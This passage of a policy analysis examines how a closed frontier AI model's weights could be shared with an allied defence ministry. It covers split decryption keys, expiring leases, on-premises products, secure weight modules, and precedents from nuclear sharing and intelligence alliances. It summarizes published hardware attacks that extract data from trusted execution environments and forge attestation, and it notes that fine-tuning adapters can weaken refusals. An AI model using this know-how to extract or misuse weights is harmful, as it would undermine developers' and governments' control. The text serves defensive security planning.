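For a two-of-three split, the method uses a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, with a random slope, say 3. It gives each party one point on the line: (1, 10) to the developer, (2, 13) to the producing state and (3, 16) to the ally. Two points are enough to draw the line, so any two parties can trace it back to 7. A party with one point can't, because lines through that point cross the axis in many different places. For larger groups, the computer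 uses a curve:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here s is the key, the other coefficients are random, and p is a prime number larger than the key. "Mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p, so the size of a share gives no hint about the key. Working out the curve takes k points.

With one share each, the three parties have these options:

| Who agrees | Can the model start? | Who can be overruled |
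|---|---|---|
| Developer and producing state | Yes, if the ally leaves its machine on | The ally |
| Developer and ally | Yes | The producing state |
| Producing state and ally | Yes | The developer |
| Only one party | No | Nobody |

The producing state has legal authority over the developer, and Anthropic complied with the June 2026 order within hours. If the state can direct the developer's share as well as its own, the ally can't start the model with its single share, even though the developer and the ally can formally overrule the state together.

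If starting the model takes k of n shares, a party that controls more than n − k shares can block it. In a two-of-three split, Washington could do this by controlling the developer's share as well as its own, so an ally worried about being cut off by Washington gains little. The split would help the ally if the developer went bankrupt or lost its share, because the two governments could still start the model.

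If the United States wanted a guaranteed veto, like the one it keeps through coded locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe, it could hold two of four shares, with three needed to start the model. Neither the United States alone nor the other two parties together could then start it. An ally that wanted independence would need enough shares to start the model held outside American control. If three of five shares were needed, for example, the ally could hold one and recruit two other allies to hold one each. Those three could start the model against American wishes, so the United States would probably refuse this arrangement.

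The split also fails if one party ever has the whole key. If the developer generated the key and kept a copy, it could unlock the model alone. A dedicated hardware device should generate the key, encrypt the weights and release only the shares. The parties should combine the shares only inside the ministry's protected memory, after each has checked the attestation report for itself. The developer would still have the original weights and could encrypt another copy with a new key, so the producing state would need legal controls as well.

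Key splitting controls only whether a machine can start running the model. Once the weights are unlocked in memory, withholding a key share doesn't stop the model, and a machine that never restarted could keep running it indefinitely.

### Making a lease expire

A lease limits how long a machine that is already running can keep using the weights. The approved software checks for a signed permission with an end date. If no renewal has arrived by that date, the software erases the key and the readable weights from memory. The ministry can't simply delete this check, because the altered software would have a different measurement and fail attestation.

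The software needs a clock that the ministry can't turn back. On an isolated network, the ministry controls the machine's ordinary clock and any outside time signal. The software could instead use a counter inside the protected processor, or limit the number of tokens the model may produce. A restart should end the lease, since otherwise the ministry might reset the count by switching the machine off and on. Each renewal should include a new random number from the machine, so that nobody can reuse an old renewal.

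If two of the three parties must sign each renewal, the three keep shared control after the model has started. A developer could deliver renewals over a network or by hand. How long each renewal should last depends partly on how long a crisis might prevent delivery.

### Closed models already on customers' premises

Google already sells something close to a sealed copy with a very short lease. Its Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API runs a model on a server in the customer's building. The customer buys and maintains the server, and Google supplies and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, confidential virtual machines (TEEs large enough to hold a whole operating system) and attestation through Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX)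 protect the weights in use.

The customer must buy a specific configuration of Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 accelerators and give Google the server's identification numbers. A Google technician then visits to install the software. The server must stay in regular contact with Google through an exchange called a heartbeat. According to Google Cloud, if the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes.

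This product supports only Gemini 2.5 Flash and needs a constant internet connection, so the ministry couldn't use it on its classified network. The ministry could use the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which needs no outside connection. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singapore government bodies among the early users of Gemini on the platform. Singapore is a close American partner rather than a treaty ally, but its use of Gemini is the nearest public precedent for the ministry's request.

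Lagonsin (2026), in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, reported in October that the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash was generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. The report doesn't explain what protects the weights there, or how Google could end a customer's use without a heartbeat. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the platform supports confidential computing on processors and accelerators, but not every installation necessarily uses it.

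A secondhand account, *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, describes another version, offered with the cloud company Cirrascale on hardware that Google doesn't own. It describes the model as vanishing when the server loses power. This would happen if the readable weights existed only in memory that loses its contents without power, although an encrypted copy could remain on disk.

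Google also plans to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a service run mainly by local partners. These partners can keep the system running for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and can block its updates (葉, 2026, *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*). Google had not announced a launch date for Gemini on the service, so it is too early to know whether the same 12-month limit will apply to the model. If it does, Google will be selling its models with cut-off times of both half an hour and a year. A developer would then find it hard to tell an ally that only a very short lease is technically possible.

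In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) extended its AI Factories service to bring Anthropic and OpenAI models into customers' own data centres, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) also covers the move. This matters to the ministry because these two companies make the restricted hacking models. Before ordering, the ministry should ask whether the service includes those models and can run offline. The developer and the producing state should ask what stops anyone from copying the weights.

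### When the ally owns the machine

A sealed copy of the weights is hardest to protect from the ministry that hosts it, because the ministry can open the server at any time. In 2025, researchers published several attacks on protected memory that relied on physical access, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. These attacks used a small device placed between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard.

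The processors encrypted the data passing through that slot. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that encrypting the same data at the same address with the same key always produced the same encrypted text. Someone who could watch or redirect the traffic could use these repetitions to extract secrets. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the threat to DDR5 and to the latest protections from Intel and AMD, and Schneier's post describes TEE.fail as low-cost and low-complexity.

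TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's accelerators, whose protection depends on trusting the processor's TEE. The researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack broke the accelerators' attestation too. For a sealed copy, this could be worse than leaking a few values from memory. If the ministry could forge a convincing attestation report, it could make an ordinary computer look like an approved one, and the key server would send that computer the key to the weights.

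The makers replied that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 among those affected, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Google's approved server uses DDR5 memory and a fifth-generation Xeon processor, the Platinum 8592+. Intel's notice doesn't mention Google's product, and an attack on the processor would not necessarily expose Gemini's weights. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that the server could withstand a physical attack by a determined owner.

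To fix this, chipmakers would have to redesign the encryption hardware inside the processor. Intel once sold a consumer version of SGX that resisted this kind of attack by changing the encryption with every write to memory, but discontinued it, partly because it reduced performance. *TEE Anchor* therefore considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

While the model runs, its weights are unencrypted in the accelerator's own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that decrypting the weights on every use would be too slow, so the chip uses access rules to stop unauthorised programs from reading them. This memory is in the same package as the accelerator, so there is no slot for an attacker to use. Reading it directly would probably take a specialised laboratory, which an allied intelligence agency might have.

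Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports on a flaw that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A malicious operator could use software alone to read and alter protected memory on AMD processors, and could forge attestation reports. Chipmakers can often repair such flaws with an update, and a key server can then refuse machines that lack it. The ministry would have to install these updates by hand, and each one could change the measurement the server is set to accept.

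The protection a sealed copy gives depends on who is trying to steal the weights. A hacker who got into the ministry's network would still have to break out of the approved software and into protected memory. An employee acting alone would have to tamper with a machine in a room that custodians enter only in pairs. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers behind one of the 2025 attacks also worried about technicians and about suppliers who might alter memory modules before delivery. The ministry can guard against all of these people, but the developer can't rely on the ministry's safeguards if the ministry itself tries to copy the weights.

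If the ally's government decided to extract the weights, the seal would probably delay it rather than stop it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warned that existing chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. A developer should therefore not send a sealed copy to a government it expects to try to break the seal.

Inspections would make cheating riskier. The memory attacks require someone to fit extra hardware, so inspectors could seal the case, photograph the boards and check them against the photographs on later visits. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse particular machines, which would help a key server reject a report from unapproved equipment. For an allied copy, the developer and the ministry should issue this endorsement jointly, because the ministry would otherwise be vouching for its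 own machines.

### What a secure weight module would add

A secure weight module would hold the weights and do all the calculations inside one tamper-resistant device. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes it because even the best TEE installations depend on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if compromised. The module would have no operating system and would accept only a few kinds of request, such as running a query through the model. If its sensors detected tampering, the device could erase its secrets.

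Banks and other organisations already use hardware security modules to guard encryption keys. These modules contain fairly simple circuits, but a secure weight module would need to enclose the equivalent of a full accelerator. Existing standards for tamper resistance weren't written to address attacks by the most capable states. Gekker and colleagues cite industry estimates that tamper resistance against such states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production.

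More than 20 AI leaders, officials and experts contributed to the rankings of priorities. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and secure weight modules eighth, but neither was among the ten most cost-effective.

Other designs would make smaller changes. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor fitted beside an existing AI chip, in an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 they thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator protects its own memory, which would remove the dependence on a trusted main processor that TEE.fail exploited. Ascend-CC also checks the order in which the accelerator runs its tasks, because an attacker might combine individually approved operations to leak data, and current chips have no defence against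 this.

A secure weight module could make the agency's other plans harder. Gekker and colleagues suggest an accelerator that performs only inference and keeps the weights in storage that can be written only once. The agency couldn't use such a device to fine-tune the model on the tax system's old programming language, and might need new hardware for each new model. The module would also have to limit or monitor queries to make distillation harder.

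The parties would also have to decide who creates, holds and replaces the keys. Gekker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor does this by default in current TEE systems, and they want the question addressed early because it has policy implications. One possible answer is a two-of-three arrangement, which the parties could try now on ordinary confidential hardware. If they started from Google's connected product, they would have to build this arrangement themselves, because the product's heartbeat gives control to Google alone.

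## Deciding who holds custody and who authorises use: lessons from nuclear sharing

Splitting the decryption key lets the developer, the United States and the ally share control of the defence ministry's sealed copy. They still have to agree who should be able to start it, and on whose authority. The United States and its allies have faced a similar question about nuclear weapons since 1943. They tried several ways of separating custody (physical possession) from the authority to use the weapons. Many of the records are now public, including complaints from officials who saw how the arrangements worked.

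### A secret promise and the 1946 cut-off

In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill approved the *Quebec Agreement*, which pooled British and American work on the atomic bomb. The two countries agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against anyone else or give information to a third country only if both consented. Because the United States was paying for most of the plants, Churchill let the president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war.

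In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short note promising that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt died seven months later. The American officials responsible had no authenticated copy of the note, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for a photocopy.

The Senate had not seen the Quebec Agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most sharing of atomic information. According to the encyclopaedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such act if senators had seen the agreement. Few people in London knew about the agreement either. The parliamentary record Hansard (1954) records the former minister Herbert Morrison insisting that nobody had told the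 War Cabinet. Churchill replied that he had sent a telegram, but that the reference to the bomb might have "slipped out at some point".

The post-war promises were also vague. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum, describes how Britain then wanted help to build reactors that made plutonium. President Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. American officials were also reluctant to help build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

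Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. The cut-off had given Britain another reason not to depend on the United States, though by Arneson's account it had already chosen to start its own production programme before the act passed.

Britain also had uranium ore to bargain with. Under a temporary deal in 1946 it received half of all newly available ore, far more than it needed, while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the United States secured most of the ore, and Britain regained access to information in nine agreed areas. This arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. The exposure of Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy in 1950 set back talks on closer cooperation.

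### Two keys for the Thor missile

In February 1958 the United States agreed to supply Britain with Thor, a ballistic missile that could reach the Soviet Union from eastern England. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain would own the missiles and the Royal Air Force would operate them. The United States would keep ownership and custody of the nuclear warheads, and both governments would have to agree to a launch. At the launch sites, a British officer and an American officer each held a key.

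The British government needed the public to see that it had a say in American nuclear operations in Britain. Twigg and Scott (2000) describe how the Labour opposition and anti-nuclear protesters questioned the government's control over these operations, and how the government sought further safeguards in the agreement.

American defence officials told Congress in 1958 that warheads would be kept separate from missiles, but the separation did not last. About two years later, Ramey wrote in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the two-key system apparently involved joining them, which gave the United States joint custody at most. Ramey worked for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress. He accepted that the change might have good operational reasons, but thought officials should have explained it before making it.

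The main reason was speed. In a letter about weapons for British fighters, the Department of Defense (1959) argued that air defence needed warheads already mounted on missiles and loaded onto alert aircraft. An American guard had much less control over a weapon on an alert aircraft than over one locked in a store.

Britain had a second key for some of the American weapons on its soil, but not all. A British officer could stop the launch of a Thor missile by refusing to turn a key. The United States owned and operated the cruise missiles it sent to Britain in the 1980s, and a British prime minister had to trust the Americans to ask before launching them. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, relied on a 1952 understanding that the two governments would control such weapons jointly (Hansard, 1983). *A matter of joint decision*, a history of a 1958 agreement on the subject, explains that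 officials had worked out procedures for consultation.

Both arrangements were meant to stop the United States from firing a weapon from Britain against Britain's wishes. The defence ministry worries instead that the United States will prevent it from using the model. A second key would not help, because the ministry can already stop the model by turning off the machine.

### American bombs on allied aircraft

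The United States also keeps nuclear bombs in Europe for allied air forces to carry. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists six bases in five European countries. American personnel guard the bombs in peacetime. In a war, the president could authorise their release to allied pilots, but the ally could still refuse to fly. French forces stationed in West Germany took part until 1966. However, France refused American nuclear weapons for any forces on its own territory unless it had primary control of them, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks of 1960. France had tested its own bomb that February.

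In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee inspected 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, accompanied by Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. *Harold M. Agnew* (Garwin, 2015) describes fighters in Germany that stood ready for take-off with German pilots and American nuclear bombs. The only protection against a rogue pilot was one American soldier with an automatic rifle at the end of the runway, who was supposed to shoot if an armed aircraft tried to leave.

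Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, later called such arrangements "token custody" in a closed session with General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces in Europe. In the transcript (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962), he complained that the law required American possession of the weapons, but that the United States had in effect handed some of them over. The law did not define custody. Holifield was willing to consider changing it, but would not let officials keep up what he called a "fiction".

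The visitors also found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris, so a genuine order might not have arrived. A pilot might also have been able to take off without permission.

### What coded locks can and cannot do

Agnew and other weapons scientists proposed a lock that would keep a weapon from working until someone entered a code. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks, later known as permissive action links, for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes advice from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims in order of difficulty:

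1. Stop a mentally disturbed individual from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent American or allied forces from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner expected the available locks to stop a disturbed individual and to deter troops from acting without permission. He thought protecting a seized weapon would need further work on devices that destroyed it if someone tried to bypass the lock. He left the legal question to others.

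The locks interrupt the circuits that arm a weapon. Early versions took codes of three or four digits. Some later ones take up to 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Designers also buried the lock deep inside the weapon, so trying to bypass it would probably ruin the weapon. The proposed secure weight module would work similarly.

A lock gives control to whoever has the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code, and that if the American custodian beside the weapon held it, control would be no tighter than before. Similarly, the model's key server gives control to whoever runs it. If the ministry ran the server alone, the lock would not stop the ministry from using the model as it liked.

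Lemnitzer worried that if an attack destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications, American troops might be left without the code needed to fire their weapons, and so be "disarmed in effect". A War on the Rocks article argues that no command system can fully reconcile the flexibility that war requires with tight control over nuclear weapons. The ministry would face the same problem if an attack stopped a lease renewal from arriving.

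Installing the locks took years. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the American missiles in Turkey still had no locks. Kennedy ordered the local American commander to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without presidential permission. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the US defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still lacked the locks. A developer that sends an ally a copy now, expecting better hardware to protect it later, could likewise leave that copy exposed for years.

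Kennedy's decision to include American forces was also controversial. Holifield wanted locks on weapons within reach of allied troops, but saw no need for them on American ships. Some White House advisers worried about treating one ally differently from another. Holifield replied that the law called for a separate judgement about each country. The case for a single rule is stronger for AI models, because the developer's own copy is also a target. If the developer needed approval from two parties to decrypt its weights, an ally would more readily accept the same restriction.

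### A British force that needs American support

Congress relaxed the law in 1958 for countries that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, as Ramey notes. Britain qualified because it had built its own bomb. Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July and began to exchange weapon designs. Congress had 60 days to review such military agreements and could block them.

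The United States then sold Britain the Polaris missile under a 1963 agreement, and later its successor, Trident. Britain builds its own submarines and is responsible for its own warheads. A British prime minister can order a launch without American permission or codes. But Britain draws its Trident missiles from a shared stock in the US state of Georgia, where the Americans maintain them. In 2014 the Trident Commission, an independent cross-party inquiry, estimated that the British force would probably last months rather than years if all American cooperation ended.

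Britain can therefore act alone in a crisis, but not for long. Similarly, an ally with readable weights could keep running the model after a dispute with Washington, but it would receive no new versions and might struggle to get replacement chips.

### The jointly owned fleet

In 1958 American policy-makers were considering a NATO authority that would hold nuclear weapons and control their use, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that year's security policy. The idea developed into the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Several NATO members would jointly own the fleet, and each ship would have a crew of mixed nationality.

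An American destroyer sailed with a multinational crew in 1964 and 1965 to show that allies could run a ship together. Agreeing on who would authorise a nuclear launch was harder. If the United States kept a veto, the allies would be paying for a force they could not use independently. If it gave up the veto, West Germany might gain some control over nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union and several NATO members opposed. President Johnson stopped pressing for the proposed nuclear fleet at the end of 1964.

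NATO settled for a committee, the Nuclear Planning Group, in which allies discuss nuclear policy without owning the weapons. Proposals for joint AI institutions will face the same problem if they have members agree to share the cost before deciding who has authority.

### The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article I of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. Article II forbids other states to receive either. Both articles cover indirect transfers as well as direct ones. Governments have disagreed for decades about whether assigning American bombs to allied aircraft complies with the treaty.

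The United States argues that it transfers no nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime, because its own forces keep the bombs. Control would pass to an ally only after a decision to go to war, when, in the American view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would no longer apply. American officials explained this reading to Soviet negotiators before the treaty was finished, and to the Senate in 1968.

Many non-aligned states reject that reading, and Russia and China have also criticised NATO's arrangements. They object that neither article contains an exception for war, and that training allied pilots and equipping their aircraft in peacetime prepares for a transfer that the treaty prohibits. The first objection is strong, but the negotiating history supports the United States, since the Soviet Union knew about the arrangements and signed the treaty anyway. Russia weakened its own criticism in 2023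 by announcing that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus on what it called the same basis.

The treaty does not cover AI models, but a sharing agreement could lead to a similar dispute. The ministry might receive an encrypted file in January and the key in June. The parties should agree beforehand which counts as the transfer, because the ministry's duties, and perhaps the need for an export licence, could depend on it.

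### Matching the arrangements to forms of access

| Nuclear arrangement | Who holds the weapon | Who can authorise its use | Closest form of model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement | Wartime partners sharing knowledge | Both governments | Full transfer, with a promise to seek consent for some uses |
| Thor | Britain had the missile and the United States the warhead | Both governments | Sealed copy that needs both governments' key shares |
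| Bombs for allied aircraft | American forces on allied bases | The US president, with the ally able to refuse | Sealed copy delivered early, with the key withheld until a crisis |
| Cruise missiles in Britain | American forces | The United States, after a promised joint decision | Hosted access from a data centre in the ally's country |
| Polaris and Trident | Britain | Britain | Full transfer, with continuing updates |
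| Multilateral Force | A jointly owned fleet | Never settled | One copy shared by several allies |

The cyber agency has not yet considered an option similar to the arrangement for the bombs kept for allied aircraft. It could use a hosted account for daily work and keep an encrypted copy of the same model as a backup. If an attack cut the undersea cables, the developer and the US government could release the key. This would be less risky than a copy that was always running, because the readable weights would not normally exist at the ally's site.

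But the key would have to reach the ally just as communications were failing. The parties could place key shares with an American embassy and the ally's own government in advance, so the two could start the model without contacting Washington. This backup would not help in a dispute with the United States, whose officials could refuse to provide their share.

### Where the comparison fails

When Britain retired the Thor missiles in 1963, the American warheads went back to the United States, and Britain could not have kept duplicates. A ministry that returned a weights file, however, might have kept a copy, and inspectors cannot count copies as they can count warheads. Remote attestation can show what an approved machine is running, but it cannot reveal a copy on another machine. Custody rules therefore have to take effect before anyone gets readable weights.

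Models are also in constant use, whereas nuclear weapons serve mainly as a deterrent. If fifty analysts each sent 200 queries a day, someone would have to approve 10,000 uses daily, which no president or minister could do. The governments would have to authorise some kinds of work in advance, such as searching the ally's own software for flaws, and require separate consent for others, such as attacking a foreign network. The Quebec Agreement's rule about use against third parties is a better precedent for this than a coded lock, which cannot distinguish a defensive query from an offensive one.

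One improper query would usually do far less harm than one nuclear explosion. The United States might therefore reasonably accept a small risk of misuse in return for better defences in allied countries, which it could not do with a bomb. Theft of the whole model would be more serious than misuse and deserves stricter controls.

A shared model may also lose its advantage sooner than a missile would. The Thor agreement was to run for at least five years, after which either government could end it with six months' notice. In 2026, open models were about half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a six-month notice period could last about as long as the shared model's advantage. The ally would do better to negotiate for a series of models than for one copy with a long guarantee. Britain similarly relies on continuing support for Trident.

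Cutting off an ally's access to a model would probably also have different results. Britain built a bomb within about six years of the 1946 act, helped by scientists who had worked on the American project. Analysts who use a finished AI model learn little about how to train one, so an ally that lost access would be more likely to switch to an open Chinese model than to build its own. The United States would then lose influence much sooner than it did with Britain.

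Finally, the US government owned the nuclear warheads it shared, while a private company owns the weights. Even if two governments signed a clear agreement, the developer could change its terms, sell the business or go bankrupt. The developer therefore has to be a party to the agreement, and its obligations should bind any company that takes over the model, because a new owner might never have seen the promises that an ally was relying on.

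## Limiting onward sharing: lessons from intelligence alliances

Once the defence ministry has a copy of the model, other organisations will ask to use it. A neighbouring government might want its own power grid checked, or a contractor might need access to repair the machines. Intelligence agencies deal with requests like these all the time, and a recipient can copy their secrets, like model weights, without the owner noticing.

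The best-documented rules come from the UKUSA agreement, which Britain and the United States signed on 5 March 1946, according to the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. It covers communications intelligence, which the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, produce by intercepting and studying foreign messages. Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time* dates Canada's entry to 1948 and Australia's and New Zealand's to 1956, and describes them as junior partners. The five countries became the Five Eyes.

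### Sharing results by default

Britain and the United States promised to give each other their communications intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine", as quoted in Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. The exchange covered everything from collecting messages to breaking codes and translating the results. The NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), a draft from four months before the signing, has separate rules for the products of this work and the methods used.

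A party could withhold a product only if the other party agreed to the exception. It could withhold a method without the other's agreement when its "special interests" required this, but it had to notify the other party and describe what it was withholding. Minutes from November 1945, also released by the NSA, show that officials had disagreed about how much to exchange and had prepared three versions of these clauses.

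Agencies also had to protect their methods when they acted on intelligence. The security rules in NSA (1946) required forces that learned of a target from intercepted messages to send out reconnaissance before attacking, or use some other deception, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack.

### The third-party rule

Neither party could work with an outside government on communications intelligence, or share any with it, without the other party's consent. Commonwealth countries had not signed the agreement, but they did not count as third parties if they accepted its main restrictions. By the time of the NSA's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), Canada, Australia and New Zealand had formally assured Britain that they would accept them. They received only the technical material relevant to their own tasks, and Britain would keep working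 with them only while they followed its security regulations.

In 1961 Britain and the United States adopted similar rules for classified information in general. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) quotes four promises by the recipient: not to release the information to a third government without approval, to protect it about as well as the supplier does, to use it only for the purpose given, and to respect private rights such as patents and trade secrets. The supplier's continuing say over its information is called originator control.

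Agencies apply these rules by marking each document. "REL TO" lists the countries that may see it, while "NOFORN" bars all foreigners. Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* compares the system to pipes and valves, because an agency can narrow one flow and leave the others open. In July 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, reportedly marked everything about the Russia-Ukraine peace talks NOFORN. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US reportedly halts intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine peace talks* (2025) says this shut out the other four members of the Five Eyes.

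The third-party rule can also keep information from people who ought to see it. Privacy International notes that governments have treated their own oversight bodies as third parties, and suggests wording that would expressly give them access. An agreement to share a model should name the ally's auditors and parliamentary overseers as permitted recipients. Otherwise, the ally's ministry may tell them that it needs Washington's consent to answer their questions.

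### Three times a partner cut back

In February 1985 New Zealand's prime minister, David Lange, refused a visit by an American destroyer because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The Americans cut military ties and sharply reduced the intelligence they supplied. But New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes, kept working with the other members and opened a new satellite interception station in 1989. Lange later complained that ministers had learned very little about the country's part in the network. New Zealand kept its ban on nuclear ships, and full intelligence cooperation with the United States did not resume until about 2009.

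The American pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine was much shorter and did more immediate harm. The United States restricted sharing on 5 March 2025, five days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued at the White House. One Ukrainian officer said his last American coordinates for a long-range drone strike had come on 3 March, according to the Daily Herald. Another said coordinates for HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had also stopped. The pause ended after talks on 11 March, when Ukraine signalled it was open to a 30-day ceasefire.

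Russia made a significant breakthrough in its Kursk region during the pause, but Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms* describes the full impact as unclear. The political effect is clearer. Carleton University's *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine* treats the episode as proof that a supplier can use intelligence as leverage. That November the Trump administration threatened to suspend aid again unless Ukraine accepted a peace framework. Bloomberg Government's *Cutoff of US Intelligence Could Harm Ukraine More Than Arms Halt* (2025) points out that losing the intelligence could be more devastating than losing American weapons, some of which Europe had replaced. The ministry would be in a similar position if it could buy more chips but had no other source for the model.

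The third case concerned how the recipient would use the intelligence. For years Britain had helped the US Coast Guard find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, so that the Coast Guard could stop them and arrest the crews. In September 2025 the US military began destroying such boats. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reports that Britain then stopped sharing intelligence about them because it believed the strikes were illegal. The article relies on unnamed sources, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called it "false" without explaining why. Canada reportedly kept working with the Coast Guard but told the Americans not to use its intelligence for strikes.

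American officials said that losing the British material would not seriously affect operations. Colombia's president also ordered a halt to intelligence sharing, which mattered more. The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks* cites figures showing that about 85% of the actionable intelligence used by the American-led task force came from Colombia.

A supplier may have legal reasons to care how an ally uses what it shares. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* argues that a state shares responsibility for an unlawful killing if it knowingly supplies the intelligence behind it, and that diplomatic assurances would not reduce this risk enough. The United States could face the same question if an ally used a shared model in an unlawful cyberattack. A supplier can stop sending intelligence reports, as Britain reportedly did,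 but once it has shared readable weights, it can withhold only later versions.

### Why reports fit these rules better than weights

Like an intelligence report, a report on a software flaw has an originator, a subject and a list of permitted readers, and the developer can send it without revealing how the model found the flaw. The existing rules for sharing intelligence would work well with one change. The developer should consent in advance to disclosure for repairs, because under a strict third-party rule the cyber agency couldn't tell a foreign vendor about a flaw in the vendor's own grid software without permission. The developer could still require separate consent before the agency publishes a report or gives it to another government.

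Model weights are more like the equipment that produces intelligence than the intelligence itself. UKUSA partners could give, lend, sell or rent each other a device, but they had to agree on the terms each time. If one agency could use a technique without paying royalties, the other might still have to pay. Similarly, an American agency's free licence to use a model might not allow it to pass the model to an ally.

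A 2021 agreement between the United States, Britain and Australia on nuclear propulsion for submarines is a better precedent for sharing weights than UKUSA, under which members exchange intelligence by default. Under the text published by the UK government (2021), a country may share information only after deciding that doing so will not create an unreasonable risk to its own defence. The developer and the producing state could make the same judgement for each recipient and each new model.

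Governments can also share the use of a system without handing it over. Australia and the United States jointly run Pine Gap, a base in central Australia from which the United States controls satellites. A model could similarly be kept in an enclave with staff from both governments. That would make it harder to move a copy of the model, or let outsiders use it, without being noticed.

Unlike a marking on a document, a sealed copy can enforce part of the third-party rule, because a copied file is useless unless the key holders unlock it on another machine. But encryption would not stop the ministry from running searches for a neighbouring government or letting a foreign official use one of its terminals. The agreement should therefore restrict use on behalf of others as well as copying.

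### Fine-tuned versions, generated data and contractors

If the cyber agency fine-tunes the model on the tax system's old programming language, the result contains work by both the developer and the agency. Under a rule described in American policy papers from 1948, published by the US State Department, Britain and the United States could each release information that was entirely their own, but needed each other's consent to release anything that came from both. If the same rule applied to the fine-tuned model, the agency would need American consent to give it to another country, and the developer would need the agency's consent to give it to another customer.

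The agency may not need to store a whole new model, however. A common method of fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone and keeps the changes in a small file called an adapter. If W is a block of original weights, the adapted block is

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner blocks of numbers. Suppose W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, or 64 million weights. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, they contain 256,000 numbers between them, only 0.4% as many.

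Both sides have good reason to require joint consent for sharing adapters too. The agency could argue that the adapter is entirely its own work, since it is almost useless without the original model. But another custodian of the same model could load it, and an adapter can weaken the model's trained refusals. The adapter might also reveal some of the agency's classified training examples.

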